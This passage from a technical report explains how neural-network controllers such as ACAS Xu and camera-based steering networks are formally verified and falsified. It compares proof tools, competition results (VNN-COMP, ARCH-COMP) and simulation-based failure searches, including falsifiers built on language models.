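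The proof also checks the separation only once a second. If two aircraft fly towards each other, each at 1,000 feet per second, the gap between them shrinks by 2,000 feet between checks, so they could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone undetected. Bak and Tran say that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

To apply the proof to a real aircraft, engineers would have to build the same rounding into its software. Bak and Tran suggest that this could help with certification, usually with a small loss of performance. Christensen and colleagues also use a finite grid, but for an open-loop guarantee. They run each network at every grid point of the original table and store the table's advice wherever the network's differs. The combined system then matches the table at every grid point, including any mistakes in the table, but the check does not cover the points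 in between.

### A faster proof of a weaker result

Bak and Tran also compared their method with Julian and Kochenderfer's earlier proof for HorizontalCAS, a simpler open-source system that advises turns. That proof fixed the aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second and used 74.1 million cells. A verifier determined which of five advisories each of 40 networks could give in each cell, which took 14.8 billion queries and 227 CPU-hours. With the same fixed speeds, Bak and Tran proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in 60.6 seconds.

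They used 128 virtual processors, so 60.6 seconds is about 2.2 processor-hours. This reduces processor time roughly a hundredfold, although the two studies used different hardware. The earlier proof is also stronger because it covers the original networks at every input in each cell, without rounding. After retraining the networks to alert more often, Julian and Kochenderfer could also allow both aircraft to deviate from their expected turn rates by up to 0.2 degrees per second.

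Allowing for more disturbances made the analysis take longer and sometimes made a proof impossible. When Julian and Kochenderfer included position errors of up to 5 per cent, analysing the networks took about 100 times as long, and they could not prove safety. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) describes a similar proof for vertical advisories, but the proof fails if the pilot can accelerate at up to 0.5 g.

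### What 300 million random runs found

For the comparison with simulation, Bak and Tran drew starting states uniformly from the operating range and flew each encounter with the original networks. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million runs for each flight case:

| Flight case | Total runs | Average NMACs per batch | Total NMACs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same altitude | 150 million | 17.07 | 1,707 | 1 in 88,000 |
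| Changing relative altitude | 150 million | 0.07 | 7 | 1 in 21 million |

The second rate is based on only seven events, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 1 in 10 million to 1 in 53 million. Neither rate measures risk in real traffic, where speeds and directions are not uniformly distributed. An earlier evaluation with realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise estimated the probability of an NMAC at about 1 in 10,000 encounters, but its simulations could not show whether the noise or the networks caused the NMACs.

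Random simulation easily finds at least one failure at constant altitude. At the measured rate, the chance that a batch of 1.5 million runs finds none is about 1 in 26 million. Finding the first failure should take about 88,000 runs on average. If each run calls a network 100 times, those runs need about 10¹¹ multiplications, which would take under two minutes on one processor doing a billion per second. This rough estimate leaves out the time needed to simulate the aircraft, but it suggests that simulation could find a first failure about as quickly as the exhaustive analysis did. Bak and Tran do not report how long their simulations took.

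When altitude changes, a run must also start the right amount of time before vertical separation is lost. About 93 per cent of batches would find no NMAC, so a tester who ran only one batch would probably miss that the system is unsafe.

The simulations also missed failures at unusual speeds. With changing altitude, the fastest equipped aircraft in a simulated NMAC flew at 343 feet per second, whereas the exhaustive analysis found a case at 964. At constant altitude, the corresponding speeds were 452 and 882.

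The figures for slow intruders are less reliable. Bak and Tran report that intruder speeds in the simulated NMACs at constant altitude had a minimum of 927.6, a mean of 997.8 and a standard deviation of 147.5 feet per second. Speeds were capped at 1,200, so with that minimum and mean the standard deviation can be at most 119, and at least one of the figures must be wrong.

### How far the comparison supports exhaustive analysis

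Bak and Tran found the failure at 964 feet per second by examining only speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second and refining the grid there, whereas the random runs covered the whole range of speeds. About 6.8 million of the 150 million runs with changing altitude fell between 950 and 1,000, and none ended in an NMAC. From these runs, a tester could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 2.3 million such encounters fail under uniform sampling. This is consistent with the exhaustive analysis, which shows that an NMAC is possible at those speeds, because the random runs only give an upper bound on how common NMACs are.

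Uniform sampling is also a weak way to find rare failures because, unlike guided search, it does not use near misses to choose later samples. The search space is small, since five numbers determine an encounter at constant altitude and six determine one with changing altitude. Bak and Tran did not test a guided search, so their results do not show that exhaustive analysis finds failures better than guided search does. Neither random nor guided simulation could have produced the proof for fast aircraft.

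The exhaustive analysis was also possible because the model has few variables. Nothing in it varies after the encounter begins, whereas the simulated pilots in the ACAS Xa search supplied up to 300 disturbance values per run. If the intruder could also turn, the number of earlier sets could multiply at every backward step.

### Closed-loop verification in 2026

Recent tools mostly verify controllers without rounding, by computing an over-approximation of the reachable set at each time step. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which four such tools attempted 12 benchmarks. On one benchmark, a version of VerticalCAS, a tool named CORA settled each of eight cases in under 0.3 seconds. But the starting sets were tiny, with the intruder between 129 and 133 feet below the aircraft and the aircraft descending at one of four exact rates.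 The property also covered only ten seconds. Bak and Tran's analysis covered the full range of speeds and directions.

On most benchmarks, the formal verification tool CORA first runs random simulations to catch easy failures, and attempts a proof only if no run fails. If a run fails, CORA recomputes it with rigorous bounds to confirm the violation.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, introduced CLIPPER, which bounds the network and the physical motion together over many time steps. This preserves relationships between variables that a tool loses if it encloses the states in a new box after every step. Where the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER divides the problem by splitting either a range of states or a neuron's input range. The researchers tested it on discrete-time versions of 12 problems from the 2025 competition. The required property held in eight, and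 CLIPPER proved it in six of those. For a four-variable model of a car, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, while two earlier tools that use a similar approach took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds.

Problems with more variables were not always harder. CLIPPER computed reachable sets for a 12-variable aeroplane in 15 seconds but could not settle a four-variable spacecraft docking problem. CORA also failed on the docking problem in the 2026 competition, although it verified a 12-variable quadrotor in 33 seconds. The simulated docking flights looked stable, but CORA's over-approximation kept growing.

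The training method can also make a controller easier to verify. In the 2026 competition, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a robot controller trained in the standard way, but 2.3 seconds to verify one with the same architecture trained on sets of possible states instead of single points.

Backward analysis is harder for most of these systems than it was for ACAS Xu, because their motion is nonlinear and the tools do not round the state. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines a long forward analysis from the starting states with a short backward analysis from the unsafe ones. The system is safe if the states found by the forward analysis include no unsafe states and do not overlap with those found by the backward analysis. For the largest controller of the four-variable car, the combined analysis took 409 seconds instead of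 2,928 to prove that the car avoids unsafe states. For a six-variable aircraft model, it was up to 1.75 times as fast at proving the same property, but slower at proving that the aircraft reaches its goal.

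## How large a neural network can be verified

The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs each, while a network that steers a car from camera images has thousands of inputs. Many image networks also have millions of weights. The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is a good guide to how large a network can currently be verified. Most of its problems involve open-loop properties, which concern a single run of a network.

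### The rules of the competition

Each instance in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Related instances form a benchmark, and their time limits normally add up to no more than six hours. Each ACAS Xu instance has a limit of 116 seconds. A tool can prove the property, produce a counterexample or reach no verdict.

According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and scores zero for no answer. Guessing therefore raises its expected score only if it is right more than 15 times in 16. The organisers run every tool on rented machines that cost the same. Ten of the 13 tools used a machine with a graphics processor (GPU) that has 24 gigabytes of memory, and the other three used one with more CPUs and no GPU.

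The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. If the violation occurs, the tools that reported a proof lose 150 points. A tool therefore loses no points for a false proof if no tool finds a counterexample.

### Bounding, tightening and splitting

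α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The tool starts with a box of inputs, such as all the images in which no pixel differs from a given photograph by more than 1/255 of the brightness range. It then uses bound propagation to compute limits that the network's output cannot exceed anywhere in the box. If the limits are too loose to settle the property, it uses branch and bound, dividing the problem into smaller cases and bounding each one separately.

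The cheapest bounds are intervals. For each neuron in turn, the tool computes the lowest and highest possible output from the intervals of the previous layer. Linear bounds are tighter because they keep track of how each neuron depends on the original inputs. Suppose a ReLU neuron's weighted sum z can range from l, which is negative, to u, which is positive. Then

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

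for any slope λ between 0 and 1. The tool can choose whichever λ gives the best result.

Consider a network with two neurons and one input x between −2 and 2:

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

The property is that y never exceeds 1.25. It is true, since the largest possible value of y is 1, but the tool has to prove it:

1. With intervals, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 3 and the second's between 0 and 2, so y is at most 3 − 0 = 3. This is too loose, because the first neuron outputs 3 only when x = 2 and the second outputs 0 only when x is zero or negative.
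2. With linear bounds, the first neuron's output is at most 0.75x + 1.5 and the second's is at least λx. Setting λ to 1 gives y ≤ 1.5 − 0.25x. This is largest at x = −2, where it equals 2, so the proof still fails.
3. Setting λ to 0.75 makes the x terms cancel and gives y ≤ 1.5. No other slope does better, so the tool has to split.
4. The tool splits on whether the second neuron is on or off. If it is on, x is between 0 and 2, the first neuron is on too, and y = (x + 1) − x = 1. If it is off, x is between −2 and 0, the first neuron's output is at most 1, and so is y.

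The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete. In the tool's name, α refers to the adjustable slopes and β to extra variables that incorporate each split's conditions into the bounds.

In a large network, one split is rarely enough. Each undecided case splits into two, and the number of cases can grow exponentially, as expected for an NP-complete problem. GPUs help because they can bound tens of thousands of cases at once. SuperSimple, an entry in the 2026 competition, searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds with adjustable slopes but never splits. It proved 544 instances, whereas α,β-CROWN proved 1,982.

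In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) measured how quickly interval bounds loosen with depth. They split the calculation between two GPUs, which halved the memory each one needed but forced them to use intervals for some neurons inside the network. For a network with two layers of 256 neurons, the final bounds matched ordinary linear bounds to about seven decimal places. With four layers they differed by up to 5.6, and with six by almost 800. The bounds were still sound but too wide to prove much.

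Memory limits the size of network that a tool can handle. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. Vorobyov and Ilyushin stored the weights in pieces across the GPUs and assembled each layer only when needed. This cut peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks without changing the bounds. During branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes took up most of the memory, and this technique does not divide them.

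### What the tools solved in 2026

The main track had 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It left 208 unsolved and got one wrong. Nearly a third of the instances came from one benchmark of small sentence classifiers, and it solved all of those. It solved 91 per cent of the remaining instances.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 instances without a recorded error. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer. Agate gave 955, NeuralSAT gave 94 and nnenum gave 58. Agate's developer blames its wrong answers on a late bug in the code that reports counterexamples.

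The results for α,β-CROWN varied greatly between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet (larger photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
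| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet16 (full-size photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

ACAS Xu is now an easy benchmark. Three tools solved all of it, and many of α,β-CROWN's proofs took about two seconds. The first checks of these properties took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. The properties are open-loop, so solving them all does not contradict the closed-loop failures that Bak and Tran found.

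The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The tool solved every instance for VGGNet16, the largest network, but some of those properties allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet more than a third of their instances remained unsolved. They contain operations that are harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU. The traffic-sign networks round many internal values to plus or minus one, and no tool proved any of their properties.

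The share of solved instances also depends on how the proposers chose them. For CIFAR-100, they removed the images that a basic linear method could verify. For the vision transformers, they also removed images for which an attack found a counterexample. The rates in the table therefore apply to difficult images and would be higher across all images.

Removing the known counterexamples made false proofs harder to detect. Another tool, Act, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances and received full marks because nobody had a counterexample to any of them. But Act gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and the transformer benchmark may not reveal unsound tools, according to its description. The 200 reported proofs are therefore weak evidence that Act verifies transformers better than the winner.

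A new benchmark draws on a larger experiment with six image classifiers, all trained to be easier to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN timed out on 5 per cent of 60,000 images. One classifier labelled 83.5 per cent of its test images correctly. For 66.0 per cent, the tool could also prove that the label stays correct when every pixel changes by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. Timeouts account for at most 6.6 points of that 17.5-point gap. In the other cases, some change within the limit makes the classifier mislabel the image, so a better verifier would not help. When the limit was 8/255, a classifier of the same design labelled 57.2 per cent of images correctly, and the tool could prove that the label stays correct for only 35.5 per cent.

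### Progress since 2025

α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 instances in the main track in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The benchmarks add up to 2,699 instances, so it solved 95 per cent, a slightly higher share than in 2026. But the 2026 track had 24 benchmarks instead of 16, and several of the additions were hard. On the 16 benchmarks that appeared in both years, some of them revised, the share rose from 95.4 per cent in 2025 to 96.5 per cent in 2026.

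Most of that gain came from CIFAR-100, where the number solved rose from 129 to 160 out of 200. On TinyImageNet it rose only from 175 to 177, and on the vision transformers, which were in a secondary track in 2025, it fell from 125 to 123. Some benchmarks use different instances each year, so small changes mean little. The networks in these three benchmarks stayed the same size, so the results show that tools solved more problems about familiar networks but show little about larger ones.

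### Rounding errors in proofs and counterexamples

Rounding can change whether a network satisfies a property such as "the score for 'stop sign' is always the highest". Near 100, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.000008 apart. If two exact scores near 100 differ by less than that, rounding can determine which one comes out higher.

In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but satisfied it on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, first requiring an exact violation on the organisers' machine and then allowing a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, the number of wrong answers in the main track rose from 62 to 495. Most of the increase came from SobolBox, which samples a network's outputs and reports "safe" if the sampled range contains no violation. Its developer acknowledges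 that this method is unsound.

On CIFAR-100, NNV came first under the exact rule and last with the tolerance. It reported proofs for 190 of the 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19. The exact rule gave both tools full credit, but with the tolerance, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong. NNV's entry included a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the false proofs.

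A tolerance can also penalise a tool for a correct proof. If the property covers inputs up to 1 and the organisers accept a counterexample at 1.000001, a tool that proved the original property loses points. In 2026 the organisers therefore required every counterexample's input to lie exactly within the allowed set. If the network's output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earned points but could not overturn another tool's proof, so two contradictory answers could both score.

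Rounding can invalidate proofs in a similar way. A verifier might compute an upper bound of 1.2499999, just under a limit of 1.25, when the exact bound is 1.2500001. Some tools guard against this. PyRAT, which finished third in 2026, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor. In the long term, the organisers aim to require proofs that a separate program can check. That would catch a verifier's mistakes but would not remove the difference between formula and machine that Szász and colleagues exploited.

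### A steering network in fog, at night and in low sun

Competition properties usually allow each pixel to change independently by a small amount, but fog and darkness change many pixels by large amounts and in related ways. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) point out in *Testing Between the Test Cases* that if the range allowed for each pixel is wide enough to include a night-time image, it also includes images that no camera could produce. They tried to describe weather and lighting more directly for networks that turn a camera image into a steering command.

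Four networks, each with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons, were trained in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Two were for a highway and two for a city road. For each road, one network was trained only on clear images, and the other was also trained on images of fog, night and low sun. The car travelled at a constant 20 miles per hour, and the network controlled only the steering.

At points along each road, the researchers recorded a clear image and an image from the identical position in one of the other conditions. They then defined a line of images between the two:

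image(s) = clear + s × (condition − clear), with s between 0 and 1

The variable s sets the strength of the change, so the verifier handles one unknown number at each position instead of thousands of pixels. Ghalan and colleagues divided the range of s into 16 parts and used CROWN to bound the steering command in each. With only four parts, one bound exceeded the limit by 7 per cent.

The limit comes from the geometry of the lane. A centred car has 0.668 metres to spare on each side. With speed v, wheelbase L and a constant steering error e in radians, the sideways drift after T seconds is about

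v²T²e/(2L)

With v = 8.94 metres per second, L = 3.005 metres and T = 1.85 seconds, a steering error of about 0.84 degrees moves the vehicle sideways by the full 0.668 metres allowed. The researchers certified a network for a condition if the change in steering, averaged over the whole route, stayed within that angle for every combination of the condition's strengths along the road.

Twelve of their 16 test cases involved fog, night or low sun. The other four compared clear images with themselves and so proved nothing. The results for the twelve were:

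| Road | Training images | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | Fog | Night, low sun |
| Highway | All four conditions | Fog, night, low sun | None |
| City | Clear only | None | Fog, night, low sun |
| City | All four conditions | Low sun | Fog, night |

The proof succeeded in five of the twelve cases. Each calculation took a few minutes on one GPU, about as long as driving the same case in the simulator. The simulated car stayed in its lane in all five certified cases and left it in five of the other seven. The remaining two cases were fog and night driving by the city network trained on all conditions, which drove successfully in both.

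For the last two refusals, the researchers found specific combinations of strengths that pushed the average error past the limit, so loose bounds were not the cause and no sound method could have certified these cases. But the combinations let the fog or darkness change from one position to the next in whatever way makes the steering worst. Real weather can vary along a road, but it is unlikely to follow such a pattern.

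Ghalan and colleagues note that ten strengths at each of 133 positions on the city road give 10¹³³ combinations, far too many to drive, but running the network on only 133 × 10 = 1,330 images would find the worst of them. This is because the steering command at each position depends only on the strength there, so the worst average is the average of the worst values at each position. Unlike those runs, the proof also covers the strengths between the ten.

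### How far the steering proof extends to driving

The certificate limits the average steering error over the route, but a much shorter error can take a car out of its lane. Suppose the steering error is five times the limit at 13 consecutive positions and zero at the other 120. The average is about half the limit, so the network passes. But the positions are 1.6 seconds apart, and an error of five times the limit would use up the car's margin in about 0.8 seconds. The researchers first tried judging each network by its worst single image, but that rejected networks that drove well.

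The limit also covers only how much the command can differ from the one the network gives on a clear image, and that command may itself be slightly wrong. In low sun on the city road, the certified network drifted 2.19 feet from the centre of the lane, which equalled the margin.

The link between the calculation and the driving is therefore empirical, based on twelve cases. The six highway cases are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers chose T by observing when the car began to leave its lane on that road. They kept the same value for the city road, so the city cases are the better test.

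Two of the city results are hard to explain. For the network trained only on clear images, the calculated error was 0.69 times the limit in full fog and 0.37 times the limit in full low sun. Both errors are acceptable, but the car left its lane on every lap. Ghalan and colleagues attribute these failures to intermediate strengths, where the error rose to 1.01 and 1.87 times the limit. But the laps were driven at full strength, so those larger errors do not explain the failures. One possible reason is that a drifting car receives images from positions that the calculation did not include. The researchers have not yet driven the car at intermediate strengths.

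A blend of two images may also differ from any real scene. Light fades exponentially as it travels through fog, so if dense fog lets through 4 per cent of the light from a distant sign, fog half as dense lets through 20 per cent. An equal blend of the clear and foggy images, however, retains 52 per cent of the sign's contrast. For night driving, the simulator switches on the car's headlights, so the intermediate images mix daylight with headlight beams. The researchers had tried a physical formula for fog, but the network reacted much more strongly to the fog this produced than to the simulator's. They left out rain because its random movement can't be represented by blending two images.

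### The missing definition of a pedestrian

Engineers would like to prove, for example, that a self-driving car's network detects the pedestrian in every image that contains one. A verifier needs a formula that defines that set of images. Even an image of 84 by 28 pixels, the size the highway networks use, has 7,056 colour values. With 256 levels for each value, there are about 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible images, nearly all of them meaningless noise. A formula that correctly picked out the ones with pedestrians would already be a perfect pedestrian detector. If a second neural network defined the set instead, the proof would only show that the two networks agree, including where both are wrong.

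Local robustness avoids the problem by starting from a photograph that a person has labelled, but the proof then covers only images very close to it. If the pedestrian takes one step, the pixels along the edges of the body change by far more than 1/255, and the proof doesn't cover the new image. MetaRoom, another benchmark in the 2026 competition, describes camera movement instead of separate pixel changes, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 instances. But the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a car at 20 miles per hour covers in about a millionth of a second.

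A generative network can also define the images. One 2026 benchmark uses a network that generates an image of the vehicle ahead from five numbers, one for its distance and four for other features of the scene. The property is that a second network estimates the distance correctly from the image, and α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 instances. The problem has about as few inputs as ACAS Xu, although the networks have up to 68 million parameters. The proof covers every image the generator can produce within the chosen ranges, but not a trailer with an unusual shape or a person standing behind the vehicle if the generator never produces one.

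Each of these methods replaces the set of real images with a smaller set that can be described exactly. Engineers then have to show that the smaller set represents the road well enough. They can approach this with data, by measuring perception errors on real images and bounding them statistically.

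## Finding failures in cars and controllers with few simulation runs

Falsification is the search for any run that violates a safety property. It needs only a simulator, whereas a verifier needs an exact description of the system and of its possible inputs. Simulation takes up most of the time, and a single run of some industrial models takes hours, so researchers compare falsification tools by how many runs they need to find a failure.

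### Turning a requirement into a score

To guide the search, most tools turn the temporal-logic formula into a number called its robustness, which is positive when the requirement holds and negative when the run violates it. The rules are simple:

- "Speed at most 120" at one moment scores 120 minus the speed.
- "Always" takes the lowest score in the time window, and "at some time" takes the highest.
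- "A and B" takes the lower of the two scores, and "A or B" takes the higher.
- "Not A" reverses the sign.

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, work through an example with a simulated car that has an automatic gearbox. The requirement is that its speed never exceeds 120 in the first 20 seconds:

□[0,20] (speed ≤ 120)

In one run, the driver holds full throttle and then releases it. The speed is 0 at the start, 82.5 after 8.3 seconds and 119.6 after 20 seconds, so the margins are 120, 37.5 and 0.4. The smallest margin is the robustness, so the run passes with 0.4. The car exceeds 120 shortly afterwards, but the window ends at 20 seconds. If the driver keeps the throttle fully open, the speed reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds. The robustness is then −0.2, and the run is a counterexample.

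Falsification is now an optimisation problem. The goal is to find the input with the lowest robustness, and the search stops as soon as robustness falls below zero. In this example, seven throttle values and three brake values, joined by smooth curves, define the whole input, so the search has ten variables.

The score can also mislead the search. Another requirement for the same car is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed stays below 35 for the first 4 seconds. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so its score is the higher of the scores for "not A" and B. Suppose the engine peaks at 4,000 and the early speed peaks at 30. "Not A" scores 1,000 and B scores 5, so the overall score is 1,000. If the early speed peaks at 40 instead, B scores −5 but the overall score is still 1,000, even though this run is closer to a violation because only the engine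 speed still has to fall. Researchers call this the scale problem.

### How the tools search

The simplest tools change the input a little, run the simulator and usually keep the change if the robustness score falls. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far, then picks a next input whose predicted score is low or very uncertain.

Other tools learn a fast imitation of the system itself, called a surrogate:

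1. Run the simulator a few times and fit the surrogate to the results.
2. Search the surrogate for a violation, which costs no simulator runs.
3. Try the input it suggests on the real simulator.
4. If the real run violates the requirement, stop. Otherwise, use the new run to improve the surrogate and search again.

A poor surrogate wastes runs but cannot produce a false counterexample, because step 3 checks each one. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) uses either a neural network or a decision tree as the surrogate. The tree takes less computation to build, and its branches show which ranges of inputs lead to low scores. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) trains a network to predict how fast each variable changes, converts it into an explicit formula,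 and computes the input that gives the lowest robustness under that formula. Engineers can build known physics into the network, so it has less to learn. Kötz and colleagues report that their method needs orders of magnitude fewer runs than optimisers that do not model the system's motion.

### The ARCH-COMP competition

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for tools that check hybrid systems, has a falsification category. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the results for eight tools. The models include the automatic gearbox, an engine's fuel control, a neural network that positions a levitating magnet, a line of five cars, a pacemaker and a steam condenser.

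Each tool attempts every requirement ten times because most of the algorithms involve chance. Each attempt is limited to 1,500 simulations. The organisers replay the submitted inputs on their own platform if it supports the model, and also report results for uniform random sampling.

The table gives some results for inputs that stay constant between fixed times. Each entry is the number of successful attempts out of ten, followed by the mean number of simulations in those attempts.

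| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO (surrogate) | CRLFal (reinforcement learning) | ForeSee (tree search) | GLLMPro (language model) | Ψ-TaLiRo (Bayesian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,132) |
| Engine speed below 4,750 for 10 s | 10 (19) | 10 (22) | 10 (21) | 7 (52) | 10 (1) | 10 (14) |
| After a shift into first gear, no other gear for 2.5 s | 10 (21) | 10 (14) | 10 (41) | 10 (34) | 10 (36) | 10 (10) |
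| If engine speed is below 3,000 for 30 s, car's speed below 50 for 8 s | 10 (472) | 4 (982) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) | 6 (782) |
| Pacemaker count reaches 8 but not more than 15 in 10 s | 6 (576) | 7 (784) | not run | 0 | 10 (5) | 10 (201) |

Random sampling does surprisingly well. Excluding five synthetic models, this part of the competition had 24 requirements, and random sampling found violations of 15 of them in all ten attempts. A high success rate on those 15 is therefore weak evidence that a tool is good.

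The simulation counts are also hard to compare, and Khandait and colleagues do not name a winner. The counts leave out failed attempts, so a tool that succeeds only in its luckiest runs looks faster than it is. CRLFal used at most 100 simulations, whereas Ψ-TaLiRo shared a budget of 1,500 among all the requirements for a model. Another tool, ATheNA, relied on search hints that its developers wrote by hand after studying each model.

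### Why tools miss some requirements

Violations of the car's speed requirement are hard to find because very few inputs cause them. In the worked example, even holding full throttle throughout exceeds the limit by only 0.2. The robustness guides a search towards high speeds, but the search must keep the throttle near its maximum and the brake near zero for almost the whole 20 seconds. ATheNA failed in all ten attempts, although its hint was to raise the throttle and reduce the brake.

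The scale problem probably explains the fourth row of the table. ARIsTEO and Ψ-TaLiRo did worse there than random sampling, which doesn't use the score and so is unaffected by the problem. ForeSee avoids comparing engine speed with car speed by choosing one part of the formula at a time and reducing that part's score. It succeeded in all ten attempts, using about half as many simulations as random sampling.

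Requirements about gears are difficult for a different reason. A gear is a whole number, so the robustness stays at a fixed level, such as 0.5, over large regions of inputs and gives no indication of which direction leads to a violation. The form of the input also matters. When inputs could jump between constant values, random sampling found a violation of the first-gear requirement after about 21 simulations. In the part of the competition where each team chose its own input shapes, random sampling succeeded in only one attempt out of ten. Sudden throttle changes may make the gearbox shift back and forth.

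One requirement for the five cars applies at every moment in the first 65 seconds. Within the next 30 seconds, the last two cars must begin a five-second period in which they stay at least 8 units apart. To violate it, the search must find a run with a 30-second window in which no such period begins. The robustness score depends on the best remaining period, so reducing the separation in one period may barely lower the score if another is nearly as good. Random sampling and ARIsTEO never found a violation, while CRLFal and ForeSee each succeeded in eight attempts. CRLFal rewards its search after each part of a run for behaviour that contributes to a violation, rather than giving one score at the end.

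No tool found a violation of the steam condenser's requirement in 2026, but this does not show that the condenser meets it. According to the 2025 results that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues cite, the surrogate-based tool FReaK, which did not take part in 2026, found a violation in all ten attempts, after an average of 45 simulations.

A method called Part-X estimates what share of all inputs violates a requirement, which is meant to make a search more informative when it finds no violation. Its estimates are not yet reliable. For the gearbox's second-gear requirement, its 95 per cent confidence interval for this share was zero to zero, even though Part-X had found a violation in all ten attempts.

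### Language models as falsifiers

GLLMPro, a new entry in 2026, uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to propose inputs. The prompt contains the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the scores of earlier attempts. The tool discards invalid or repeated proposals, simulates the rest and adds their scores to the prompt.

GLLMPro found violations of the limits on car speed and engine speed with its first simulation in every attempt. For the pacemaker it needed about five simulations, whereas random sampling needed hundreds and failed in four of ten attempts. GLLMPro did worse than random sampling on some other requirements. For one requirement on the five cars, random sampling needed 37 simulations on average and never failed, while GLLMPro failed three times and averaged 251 simulations in its other attempts.

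Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built a similar tool, LLM-Falsifier, and compared it with the 2025 competitors on 21 requirements. Using GPT-5 mini, it ranked first or tied for first on 14 of them. On six requirements, its first simulation found a violation in all ten attempts.

To find out what the language model contributes, they removed information from the prompt and repeated the tests with a smaller model, GPT-5 nano. When the prompt listed only numbered inputs and past scores, the model needed 25.2 simulations on average to violate the speed limit and failed to do so once. When the prompt also named the throttle, the brake and the speed and included the formula, the model needed 1.4 simulations on average and always succeeded. Ordinary knowledge about cars therefore replaced most of the search. An engineer has that knowledge too, and could try holding the throttle and the brake each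 at its minimum or maximum. That gives only four combinations, and one of them violates the limit.

Some first-time successes don't require such knowledge. GPT-5 nano violated one magnet requirement with its first simulation even when the prompt contained neither names nor the formula, probably because a simple default guess, such as one value held throughout, happens to violate it.

LLM-Falsifier never found a violation of the steam condenser's requirement, the requirements on first and fourth gear, or a version of the magnet requirement that is harder to violate because it tolerates larger position errors. FReaK had found violations of all four in every attempt. The comparison is somewhat unfair because LLM-Falsifier had a budget of 100 simulations and FReaK had 1,500, but FReaK needed fewer than 50 on average for each of the four.

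Each step with GPT-5 mini took about 82 seconds on the gearbox model, so the method saves time only if each simulation is slow. Both tools used OpenAI models from 2025. Larger models that reasoned for longer generally needed fewer simulations, so newer models may do better.

### Tree search and deep reinforcement learning at the crosswalk

The competition's tools look for any violation. In the crosswalk study, Koren and colleagues instead used AST to look for the most likely collision. They compared two ways of running the search, which had 600 variables with one pedestrian and 1,200 with two.

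The first method was the seed-based tree search that Lee and colleagues had used on ACAS X. The second was deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network takes the pedestrians' positions and speeds relative to the car and outputs an average for the next disturbance. The simulator draws the actual disturbance from a bell curve around that average. After each batch of 4,000 steps, the algorithm adjusts the network to make disturbances that led to higher rewards more likely.

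Unlike a search over seeds, the network can apply what it has learned in one situation to similar ones, but it needs to read the simulator's state.

The table gives the number of simulator steps and the reward for the collision found. The reward is a stand-in for likelihood, and a value closer to zero means a more likely run.

| Scene | Steps, one tree search | Steps, deep learning | Reward, tree search | Same, sensor errors set to zero | Reward, deep learning |
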